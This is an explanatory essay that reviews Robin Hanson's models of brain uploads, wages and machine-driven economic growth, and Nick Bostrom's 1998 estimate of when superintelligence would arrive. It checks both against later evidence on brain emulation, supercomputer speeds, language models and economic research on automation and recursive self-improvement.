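In 1994, Hanson compared an upload who makes many poor copies to parents who spend their money on children instead of having more leisure. He argued that a copy that earns little but is glad to exist has lost nothing, since otherwise it would not have existed. In *The Age of Em* he added that poor uploads need not suffer hunger, sickness or grime, and that almost all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago. Caplan replied that no middle-class parent would be comforted by this if their own child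 were going to earn a subsistence wage. Hanson said he had been asking readers to remember a fact, and that it was not his job to make them like the future.

A more serious problem with relying on what the copies want is that their wish to go on living would be much weaker evidence of a life worth living than an ordinary person's is. In Hanson's world, lenders choose minds because they will accept hard lives, and may even alter them with drugs to make them more willing. Such minds would say they were glad to exist whether their lives were good or barely tolerable.

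Alexander thought selection would go further and produce drugged workers who never thought about anything except their task. He doubted that calling them conscious would mean much. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, also on Overcoming Bias, that breaks, wandering thoughts, friendship and love help people work well, so employers would want to keep them. He pointed out that Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding job, was the kind of person an em economy would copy unchanged. A reader commented that if researchers could trim a mind to use 10 per cent less computing for the same work, its copies would take over an industry. This follows from Hanson's own argument about wages. It doesn't show that researchers would trim the human parts of the mind, and Hanson claimed only that those parts would last through the early em era.

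### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Scientists have made the most progress in mapping brains. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) list several complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly and estimate that the cost of mapping each nerve cell has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on larval fish. No one has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. Maximilian Schons, who led the report, wrote in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that new methods could produce such a map in about five years for $100 million. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected it to take up to 17 years and cost billions.

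Working out what the mapped parts do is much harder, and Hanson's second step depends on it. No one has recorded every electrical pulse from nearly all the nerve cells of any animal's brain at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge. They do not know which biological details a faithful copy needs. Hanson may still be right that nobody has to understand how the whole brain thinks, but he gave little idea of how hard it would be to understand its smallest units.

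Attempts to emulate a fruit fly's brain show how much is still missing. In 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulation of a fly's brain, with more than 125,000 nerve cells, to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. That September, after programmers had used a newer fly map to play video games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the game demonstrations he could check relied on extra training or barely used what the fly saw. A wiring diagram gives the number of connections between two cells but omits their exact strength and delay, and the cells' electrical properties. The simplest published simulation gives every cell identical properties.

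Most emulations also leave out learning. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum post written with the help of an AI system, a model with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could form no new memories, so it could not learn a trade, as Hanson's workers must. The post estimates that running one human emulation at normal speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips. In 1994 Hanson imagined an upload seven millimetres tall that ran 260 times faster than a person on 16 watts, using tiny mechanical computers that nobody has built. As long as an upload needs a large data centre, it would be difficult to copy secretly and would not undercut anyone's wages.

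Schons expects a human emulation within the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. Past difficulties are a reason for caution. The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with about a billion euros, but several goals it took over from an older project proved harder than expected.

### Did artificial intelligence come first?

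Hanson became more confident in his scenario after the book came out. In the book he expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if its assumptions held, and at least 5 per cent overall. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a later Overcoming Bias post, he put the overall chance that the book would be a useful guide at 80 per cent. He reasoned that software was beating people partly because it ran on better hardware, so ems would win back many jobs once they could use the same machines. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, which appeared after the language model GPT-3, he still gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI and thought emulation "a bit more likely" than language models to get there first.

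Artificial intelligence has since clearly won the race with uploading that Hanson described, even if people disagree about whether it matches humans at everything. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who still does household chores but does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. This is one expert's opinion about one kind of work, but no upload of any animal can do paid work at all.

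The first step in Hanson's argument failed because he assumed that programmers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Developers have since found a way around that problem without copying a brain, by building language models that learn from huge amounts of text and whose workings they do not fully understand.

The wage argument holds despite this mistake, because it requires only that someone can cheaply copy a worker as good as a person. Hanson's predictions about the copies' values apply less easily to AI, because they assume that the copies are made from human minds that must agree to be copied. In a footnote to the 1994 essay, he gave readers the same financial advice in case AI came before uploads, which was to own something besides their ability to work.

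## Hanson's models of economic growth with intelligent machines

In 1994 Hanson argued that cheap copies of workers would lower wages and raise total wealth. In September 1998 *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* put this argument into equations that apply to any machine able to do a person's job, whether an upload or a program. Hanson changed one part of a standard textbook growth model and chose cautious figures. The world economy's growth rate in the model still rose from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year. A 2001 version gives about 40 per cent.

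### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs to production are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if one can do the work of the other. A spreadsheet complements the accountant who uses it to serve more clients and substitutes for the clerk who used to add up her columns. Economists had discussed machines that substitute for workers since David Ricardo in 1821, but wages had mostly risen as the use of machinery grew. Hanson wanted one model that could explain why wages had risen with machinery and show how that pattern might end.

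He used a production function, a formula that gives total output from the amount of each input:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is what the world produces in a year, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education, and A is the general level of technology. The exponents determine how much output rises with each input. Hanson set labour's exponent, α, at 0.25, so doubling labour multiplies output by 2^0.25, or about 1.19. He set the exponent for other capital at 0.5 and the one for computers at 0.02. Because the formula multiplies the inputs together, each complements the others, so an extra computer makes an hour of human work more productive.

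Intelligent machines enter through one short equation:

L = H + U

H is human labour and U is the work of machines intelligent enough to replace people. The formula adds them, so an hour of machine work counts the same as an hour of human labour.

Growth in the model is exogenous, meaning that its causes do not depend on the size of the economy. Population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, general technology improves by 1 per cent a year, and the price of computers halves every two years. Hanson chose this assumption so that nobody could attribute a dramatic result to a feedback loop he had built in.

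### Why wages rise and then fall

In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more unit of labour adds to output, which in this model is α × Y / L. As long as intelligent machines cost too much to use, all labour is human. Output grows by 4.3 per cent a year and the population by 1.5, so wages rise by about 2.8 per cent a year and double every 25 years.

The reversal comes from the cost of owning a machine. An investor who buys a computer needs it to earn the interest she could have had elsewhere, plus the value it loses as newer ones get cheaper. With prices halving every two years, that loss is about 35 per cent a year. If interest is 5 per cent and a machine that can do a worker's job costs $1 million, it has to earn about $400,000 a year, so nobody will use it to replace a worker paid $40,000. Once the price drops to $100,000, it has to earn only $40,000, and investors start to buy.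 After that, employers will not pay a person more than the machine costs, so wages halve every two years along with computer prices. Faster growth would raise interest rates and delay the fall, but Hanson assumed that rates would then stay constant.

A person's income need not fall with her wage. Suppose that when the fall begins, a woman earns $40,000 and also has investments. They let her spend $2,000 a year and reinvest enough to keep her share of the world's capital constant. At Hanson's growth rate of 45 per cent, her position changes as follows:

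| Years later | Wage | Spending money from investments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $4,900 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $12,100 |
| 6 | $5,000 | $29,800 |
| 10 | $1,250 | $180,000 |

She has a few bad years and then becomes rich, while a neighbour with no investments is left with $1,250. When a critic on a mailing list accused Hanson of predicting poverty for all, he replied that his results allowed for either extreme, with humans getting everything the economy produces for consumption or only as much per head as the machines.

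The machines do get poorer, because in this example their number doubles about every ten months, faster than output grows. This is the same outcome as in the upload essay, where copying continued until pay barely covered the cost of running a copy.

### Why growth rises tenfold

Hanson derived a formula for steady growth that holds both before and after the change:

growth of output = (growth of A + α̃ × growth of H + γ̃ × yearly fall in computer prices) / (1 − β − γ̃)

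α̃ is the weight of work that only humans do, and γ̃ is the weight of everything that computers do. When intelligent machines take over, the 0.25 that belonged to human labour moves to computers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General technology | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human population | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.38 | 0 |
| Cheaper computers | 0.02 × 34.7 = 0.69 | 0.27 × 34.7 = 9.36 |
| Total | 2.07 | 10.36 |
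| Divided by | 1 − 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.27 = 0.23 |
| Growth per year | 4.3% | 45% |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months |

The total rises fivefold because work that used to depend on a slowly growing population now depends on rapidly falling prices. The divisor roughly halves because the economy can now use extra output to manufacture workers, whereas before it could only build factories to produce more. At the 2001 version's growth rate of 40 per cent a year, the economy doubles in about two years.

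Hanson varied his assumptions to see how much they affected the result. If customers insist on being served by humans in some jobs, so that people keep a weight of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months and human wages rise with it. If all three exponents are raised by a fifth, output doubles in less than six months. The exponents then sum to 0.92, which is close to 1, the value growth theory often uses. At 1 the divisor becomes zero and steady growth is impossible. Growth also depends on how fast computer prices fall, and the formula would give about 25 per cent if they halved every four years.

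Hanson also tried an endogenous version, in which technology improves with experience of production. Reducing the human weight from 0.25 to 0.241 in this version cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. The model is too unstable to forecast anything if growth goes from ordinary to explosive when computers take over one hundredth of production. Hanson was sensible to rely on the exogenous version.

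### A fast mode around 2150

Three months earlier, Hanson had doubted that any single technology could speed up growth so much. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) treated growth as a matter of supply and demand for investment. Savers supply capital if the return makes up for waiting, and new technology creates demand for it by opening up profitable projects. Most projects need many inputs, so greatly improving one achieves little. Even free electricity would have only a minor effect at first, because most of what customers pay covers delivery. To produce very rapid growth, a technology would have to raise the return on the worst investment anyone in the world still makes.

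Hanson thought that all new technologies together might eventually do this. Savers demand a return of about 3 per cent plus the growth rate of consumption per person. In 1995 that growth rate was 2 per cent, so the return was 5 per cent. The population was growing by 1.4 per cent, so total growth was 3.4 per cent, or 68 per cent of the return. He estimated this fraction at 34 per cent for 1825 and 50 per cent for 1905. If it reached 90 per cent and population growth did not change, consumption per person would grow by 13 per cent a year under his equations. At 99 per cent, it would grow by 157 per cent a year. A straight line through the past figures reaches 100 per cent around 2150.

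Bostrom pointed out in a published comment that the line depended on three data points, since Hanson called the figure for 1750 very crude. He suggested that people might also save more because plagues and greedy kings threatened their savings less than before. He thought superintelligence and nanotechnology would each quickly lead to the other and could be broad enough to meet Hanson's conditions. Hanson agreed that the extrapolation was "especially problematic" and did not expect better data to support a straight line. He was more sceptical than Bostrom that early breakthroughs would quickly produce more advanced ones.

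The September model does not contradict the June paper if machines can do every job, because they would then remove the shortage of skilled labour everywhere at once. But Hanson assumed this ability in the model without arguing for it.

### Hunting, farming and industry

Hanson's other historical paper looks for a pattern in two million years of growth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world product, with newer population figures for prehistory. Hanson proposed that the economy has passed through a few modes, each with its own constant growth rate, and that a faster mode starts small within the old economy until it dominates. He fitted the 54 data points in two ways. One simply adds four exponential curves together. He preferred the other, which combines three curves in a formula that allows a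 change of mode to be sudden or gradual. These are the doubling times in the version of May 2000, with the date at which each mode begins to dominate:

| Mode | Four curves added | Three curves combined |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years, from 2 million BC | 224,000 years, from 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years, from 4700 BC | 909 years, from 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years, from 1730 | none |
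| Industry | 15 years, from 1903 | 6.3 years, from 2020 |

In Hanson's preferred fit, the world economy grew about 240 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 150 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next mode is faster than industry by a similar factor, the doubling time of world product would shrink from 6.3 years to between one and three weeks. The date of this change is much less certain. Each earlier mode multiplied world product by a few hundred before the next took over, and by that standard the new mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson got 2072 by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, and dates from 2067 to 2120 by counting in a different way.

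The two fits match the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 per cent, but give different forecasts. Under the simple sum, the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. The forecast also changed over thirty months as Hanson revised the work, though nothing happened in the world economy in that time to justify the change. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list post from June 1998, Hanson expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. By September his median was one to two years, starting around 2025, and his December 2000 abstract described a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

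He tested the method by fitting the curves only to data up to 1900 and then predicting the twentieth century. The simple sum did very well, with a 35-fold increase against an actual 37-fold one. The formula he preferred predicted only a 22-fold increase. The years since 2000 are a further test. By my reading of the formula's parameters the preferred fit implies

 growth of about 5.5 per cent a year by 2020, and a world product in 2019 about 2.7 times that of 2000. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that it doubled. De Long's series gives extra credit for new kinds of goods, which explains part of the gap, but growth did not speed up as the fit required.

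Human history contains only two changes of mode, very few to extrapolate from. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* accepts Hanson's forecast as a reasonable best guess if the modes follow a pattern, but finds no strong reason to think that they do. Roodman fitted the same kind of history without any modes, as one continuous acceleration in which a larger economy has more people and ideas and so grows faster. In his model, world product becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047. He knows this is physically impossible, and reads it as a sign that the economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. In a 1960 curve of the same type, the human population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026.

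AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* suggests that the acceleration stopped because birth rates fall as countries become rich, so extra wealth no longer produces extra people. Intelligent machines could restore that link, which makes Hanson's growth model a better argument for a new growth mode than his curve-fitting. The early data are also weak, as Hanson conceded in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*. In the discussion of Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built an elaborate statistical model wrote that the figures are so bad that mathematics may add little to verbal debate.

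### Jobs that hold up the rest

The most important later criticism concerns how the formula combines different jobs. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built on an observation by the economist William Baumol. A string quartet needs as many players as in Beethoven's day, while factories need far fewer workers, so concerts have become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Likewise, essential tasks that are hard to improve may limit growth, however good machines become at everything else.

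Suppose production needs two equally important tasks, and machines make one of them 100 times more abundant. Hanson's type of formula multiplies the square roots of the two amounts, so output rises tenfold and would keep rising if that task became more abundant still. If the tasks are harder to substitute for each other, output may be the harmonic mean of the two amounts. Output then rises to only 1.98 times its original level, and it could never more than double, however abundant that task became.

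The omission of bottlenecks matters most for Hanson's variation in which only humans can do some jobs. In his formula those jobs keep the same small weight, and the economy still grows by about 31 per cent a year. With bottlenecks, those jobs would take a growing share of total spending, and growth would slow towards the rate at which people get better at them. The people doing them would also be very well paid. The omission is surprising because Hanson had made the case for bottlenecks himself in June 1998.

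Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, studied American data to see how strong these limits have been. They found that machines' productivity at their tasks had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs, so an economy gains by moving tasks from people to machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports that they attribute about half of past growth to automation. Their forecasts vary greatly with how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites a projection that output will be only 4 per cent higher by 2040. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by then. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even this is too slow, and expects at least 30 per cent because it expects automation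 to come earlier.

Both sides can agree with Hanson about a world in which machines do everything, but they disagree about how long people will keep doing the last human tasks. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate much until machines can do the vast majority of tasks. The effect on wages is also less certain than Hanson's main model suggests. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and found that automating production tends to raise growth and reduce labour's share of income, while wages may rise or fall.

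### Research that speeds up research

Hanson kept invention outside his main model, but later economists have focused on what happens if machines also invent. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains that with enough automation, doubling capital and improving technology would more than double output, and growth would keep accelerating. It considers several objections, including bottlenecks and the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

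Ideas get harder to find as research advances, so better research machines also face harder problems. This is a serious obstacle to an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out that an explosion requires the pace of further improvements to rise by more than 1 per cent when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, with no extra people or computers. Machines that can design better machines may therefore not set off the explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow, because each improvement can make the next one too hard to find.

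Cunningham and colleagues then used a common index of AI capability to estimate roughly that progress would speed itself up only if each one-point rise made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports from engineers suggest a gain of about 9 per cent per point since the first coding agents came out, though Cunningham and colleagues warn that both figures are very uncertain and that the second has been rising. They also point out that AI systems could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much more useful to the rest of the economy.

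Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated a more extreme case in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, with all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors automated. Their model economy reached infinite growth within six years. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the usual assumption in such models that research can be divided among any number of workers. A million copies of a scientist cannot do a million times as much if each experiment depends on the result of the last. This objection applies less strongly to Hanson's idea of filling every gap in the workforce with more machines, since most jobs are easier to divide up than research.

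### Growth and wages so far

World output grew by a little over 3 per cent a year in the mid-2020s, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years. Roodman found that American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, and that this growth has been remarkably steady. The historical projection that Hanson cited in September 1998 gave a median date of about 2025 for when output would start doubling every one or two years, but these figures show no sign of that.

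American wages are higher after inflation than they were in 1998, and workers still receive more than half of the national income. This is consistent with Hanson's growth model, which predicts that wages will rise until machines can do most jobs, but it doesn't confirm the fall he predicts afterwards. In a more realistic version of the model, computers take over jobs one after another, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. In Hanson's example, computers' share of job types rises from 25 to 75 per cent in four years. His equations imply that wages would fall by about 6 per cent a year during that time, while output per person would grow by 22 per cent a year. The jump in economic growth would therefore be much easier to notice than the first fall in wages.

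## Bostrom's 1998 estimate of when superintelligence would arrive

Hanson's growth models assume machines that can do a person's job, but he did not derive a date for them. Bostrom tried to. Bostrom (1997) circulated an early version of *How Long Before Superintelligence?* in December 1997 and revised it the following year. He set out the case for expecting superhuman artificial intelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century, which ends in 2033. His argument has five steps:

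1. The human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second (ops). The first number is a 1 followed by fourteen zeros.
2. If computers keep improving at their past rate, the fastest will reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.
3. By about 2012, neuroscientists may know enough about how the brain learns for programmers to copy its methods.
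4. Once a machine matches human intelligence, superintelligence will soon follow.
5. People will build such machines whether or not anyone can guarantee that they are safe.

### Counting the brain's operations

Bostrom got his upper figure by multiplying four rough numbers. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, or nerve cells. Each has about 5,000 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. A synapse carries about 100 signals a second, and he allowed 5 bits of information for each signal:

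10^11 × 5×10^3 × 10^2 × 5 = 2.5×10^17

Bostrom wrote the result as 10^17. He thought the true figure could not be much higher, but that it might be much lower because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. A computer might imitate such a group without simulating every neuron in it.

The lower figure comes from Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, who compared the retina with robot-vision programs that do a similar job:

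1. The optic nerve has a million fibres, and each reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image.
2. A program needs about 100 instructions for one such report, so it needs 100 million for the whole image.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10^9 instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it should need 10^14.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), Moravec recalled his earlier estimates of 10^12 ops in the 1970s, from counting switching operations, and 10^13 in the 1980s, from the retina. The estimate rose to 10^14 when he scaled the retina up by volume instead of by number of neurons. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, objected in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that the retina is thin, flat and highly optimised, so it may be a poor guide to the dense network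 of the cortex. Counting neurons would make Moravec's estimate smaller, not larger as Sandberg thought, since by Sandberg's own figures the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Sandberg's separate estimate, from signals between columns of cortical cells, was 10^16. Bostrom expected the retina to be less wasteful than the cortex, if anything, so he saw no reason to raise the lower figure.

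Later estimates mostly overlap with Bostrom's range. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts and found 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough, and saw less than a 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. He gave less weight to scaling up from the retina than to modelling the brain's mechanisms. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses his figure of 10^15, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 as a deliberately rough benchmark.

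Other researchers have made higher estimates. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, cites a collection of estimates with a median of 10^18. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives between 8.6×10^16 and 1.7×10^18 by one method and 6.2×10^18 by another. Bostrom was therefore too confident that the true figure could not be far above 10^17. But his rate of 100 signals a second now looks much too high. A rate of one signal a second is closer to later estimates for the cortex, and with that rate his formula gives 2.5×10^15.

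These disagreements have a limited effect on his dates. If computers double in speed every 12 to 18 months, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by only three to five years. Even Carlsmith's 10^21 would put the hardware only 13 to 20 years later than 10^17 would.

### Moore's law and the dates

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of components on a microchip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. People have since used "Moore's law" for several trends. Bostrom proposed using it for the growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, which could continue even if transistors stopped shrinking. He took 18 months as the usual doubling time and 12 months as the most recent one.

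The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5×10^12 ops. To reach 10^14, computers had to become 67 times as fast, which takes about six doublings. The table gives the dates for each target, calculated the same way.

| Target in ops | Doublings needed | Date at 12 months each | Date at 18 months each | Bostrom's dates | Year a supercomputer passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 | 2004 and 2008 | 2005 |
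| 10^17 | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | none that fit | 2018 |
| 2.5×10^17 | 17.3 | spring of 2015 | end of 2023 | 2015 and 2024 | 2020 |

Bostrom gave 2015 and 2024 as the dates for reaching 10^17, but those dates match the unrounded figure of 2.5×10^17. He evidently rounded the figure in the text and used the exact one in his calculation. His date of 2008 is about a year later than his assumptions imply.

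The hardware forecast was very accurate. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6×10^14 ops. According to ServerWatch's *Top500 Supercomputer List Crowns New U.S. Champ* (2018), the American machine Summit was the first to pass 10^17, at 1.22×10^17. Carlsmith put the Japanese machine Fugaku at about 4×10^17 in 2020. From December 1997 to Summit's debut in June 2018, the record doubled about every 15 months, halfway between the two doubling times Bostrom assumed.

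Growth then slowed. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) ranks the Chinese machine LineShine first at 2.2×10^18 operations per second, only 18 times as fast as Summit eight years earlier, which is a doubling time of nearly two years. Bostrom had warned that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012. Both of his upper dates fall after that, so by his own account he could not use the trend to establish them, though it lasted long enough to confirm them.

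The comparison between brains and supercomputers is loose, because the ranking measures arithmetic on 64-bit numbers while Bostrom counted bits in nerve signals. Neural networks can manage with less precise arithmetic, which computers do faster. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026) reports that LineShine reached 7.9×10^18 operations per second on a test that allows less precise arithmetic.

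Bostrom expected AI researchers to wait up to another decade for machines as powerful as the best supercomputers. Moravec had asked why anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one human when millions of real ones were available. AI companies have since overtaken the national laboratories in computing power. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) puts the two largest AI sites at the equivalent of about 2.1 million H100 chips. Nvidia's H100 can do roughly 10^15 low-precision operations a second, which matches Carlsmith's figure for a brain. The two sites together have more than 8,000 times Bostrom's upper figure. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes the record low number of new supercomputers on the November list to demand from such data centres.

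Bostrom was less successful with memory, which he argued was almost certainly no harder to provide than speed. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the strengths of all the synapses in his brain simulation, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so he had to regenerate the connections at every step. Carlsmith reports this case and adds that speed is often not what limits AI or brain modelling.

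### Learning like a child

Bostrom wanted a machine that learned as a child does, from cameras, microphones and robot limbs. It would need the brain's learning rules and a suitable initial structure. If the brain relied on a huge amount of inborn wiring, neuroscientists might take a very long time to work out that structure. He did not expect people to write an intelligent program line by line, and he doubted that projects such as Cyc, whose staff had spent more than a decade typing in facts and rules of thumb, would persuade a sceptic.

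Bostrom cited several findings to argue that the cortex starts out as a fairly general learning device. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the part of a newborn ferret's cortex that normally handles sound, that part became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Infants often recover from damage to one cortical area because another takes over its work. The cortex also looks much the same across areas and species. Human intelligence evolved too quickly for evolution to have built much detailed knowledge into the parts of the brain that set people apart from apes.

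Bostrom raised the objection that whales and dolphins have larger cortices than people but no abstract language. He described an experiment in which a dolphin learned to work a mechanism that released fish on both sides of a net. The experimenters then moved that dolphin to the other side and put a second one next to the mechanism. The second dolphin took as long to learn the trick as the first had, so the first had apparently not told it what to do. Bostrom replied that the crucial difference between these animals and people might be small, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. But a small difference could still be hard to find, and programmers who missed it might build a machine that, like a whale, had a large brain but no abstract language.

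Bostrom made "a wild guess" that neuroscience would supply the basic principles in fifteen years, by 2012. He was optimistic because computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier. Neuroscience did not supply the principles by then, and nobody has yet convincingly emulated even a fly's brain. But 2012 was an important year for AI because a team at the University of Toronto won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network of about 650,000 artificial neurons. The team had trained the network by backpropagation, a method that Bostrom knew about and had largely set aside.

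### The method that worked

In backpropagation, a program compares each output of a network with the correct answer. It then works backwards to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts every connection slightly to reduce it. Bostrom wrote that the method worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but that training time increased dramatically with size. He also objected that it needed a correct answer for every output, and he could not see where these would come from outside "certain well-defined specialized tasks".

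Bostrom preferred Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together and doesn't require correct answers to learn from. He called it "perfectly scaleable" in the 1997 version, but in the revised paper he said only that it might scale better than backpropagation and that it probably needed to be combined with learning by reward.

Both of his objections to backpropagation turned out to be wrong. Developers now use it to train networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable connections. To train a language model, they hide the next word of a text and have the network predict it, so the text supplies the correct answer. This is a well-defined, specialised task, but a network has to learn a lot about the world to do it well. Language models learned mainly from written text, without the robot limbs and continuous sensory input that Bostrom had planned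 to provide.

Bostrom's argument from ferrets and Braille readers has held up better than his choice of learning rule. Neural networks with similar designs can learn to handle text, pictures or sound, and their designers build in little knowledge of any of these. This supports his view that a general learner can acquire specialised skills from experience, though it does not show that the cortex works the same way.

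Bostrom also left training out of his calculation. A computer that merely matched the brain's speed would need about twenty years to learn what a person learns by the age of twenty. A machine ten times as fast could do it in two years, but by Bostrom's doubling times it would arrive three to five years after the slower one. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10^10 operations to label one picture but took about 10^19 to train.

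Moravec's prediction was closer to present practice. He predicted that manufacturers would process large sets of training data on large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, and copy the results into every robot they sold.

### Slow computers or missing knowledge

Bostrom argued that the decades of disappointment in artificial intelligence, which sceptics in the 1990s could cite, were due to early machines being far too slow. He relied on Moravec's account of why they were slow. From 1960 to 1990, computers became vastly cheaper, but AI researchers' budgets shrank almost as quickly. Researchers went from sharing machines that cost millions of dollars to using $10,000 workstations, and had about a million instructions per second throughout. Moravec compared this to roughly the power of an insect's nervous system.

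Hanson challenged this account in the peer commentary. He asked whether, if computer speed was what held researchers back, it would help to fire most of them and give supercomputers to the rest. Moravec worked out an example in which 1,000 researchers would build machines with full human performance in year 20. Ten researchers with the same budget would have powerful enough hardware in year 14, but he doubted that they could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that if the number of researchers was no obstacle, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

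He also objected that Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems they believed depended on how much a program knew, and faster computers would not necessarily help with those. John McCarthy, a founder of the field and once Moravec's adviser, had made a stronger objection in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and he thought existing computers might be fast enough if people programmed them well.

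Later events support Moravec and Bostrom's view that speed was important. Backpropagation was already well known in the 1980s, but it achieved far more once researchers could run it on much faster machines. Hanson was still right that knowledge mattered, though networks acquired it from their training text, so nobody had to enter it by hand. Supercomputers passed 10^14 ops in 2005 without producing anything close to human-level AI. Bostrom's earlier date was always doubtful on his own account, since a computer could match the brain at that speed only if programmers could replace groups of a thousand neurons with something much simpler. He admitted that they might have to build a whole artificial brain before they learned how to do this.

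Moravec's earlier forecasts are another reason for caution. He wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) that engineers could close the gap between computers and brains within ten years. By the late 1990s he expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s. That forecast was much better, since a single chip costing about $10,000 already reached his 10^14 operations per second in 2020.

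### From human level to superintelligence

Bostrom expected little delay between human-level AI and superintelligence. In the 1997 version, his main reason was that AI would help to build better AI, which would help to build better AI still. He also said it might be possible to copy skills from one machine to another. In the revised paper, he added that faster hardware would make the same mind think faster and that investors would put in more money.

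Bostrom wrote that "a few more doublings" after the first would lead to weak superintelligence, but hardware alone would take longer than this suggests. Making a human-like mind run a thousand times as fast takes ten doublings, or fifteen years at 18 months each. Self-improvement could be quicker, but Bostrom did not estimate how much each generation of machines would improve the next, or ask whether improvements would become harder to find. Economists have since shown that the outcome depends on both.

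Bostrom was right that AI would be easy to copy. Once a company has trained a network, it can run as many copies as its hardware supports, all with the same skills, whereas a human expert has to teach each student separately.

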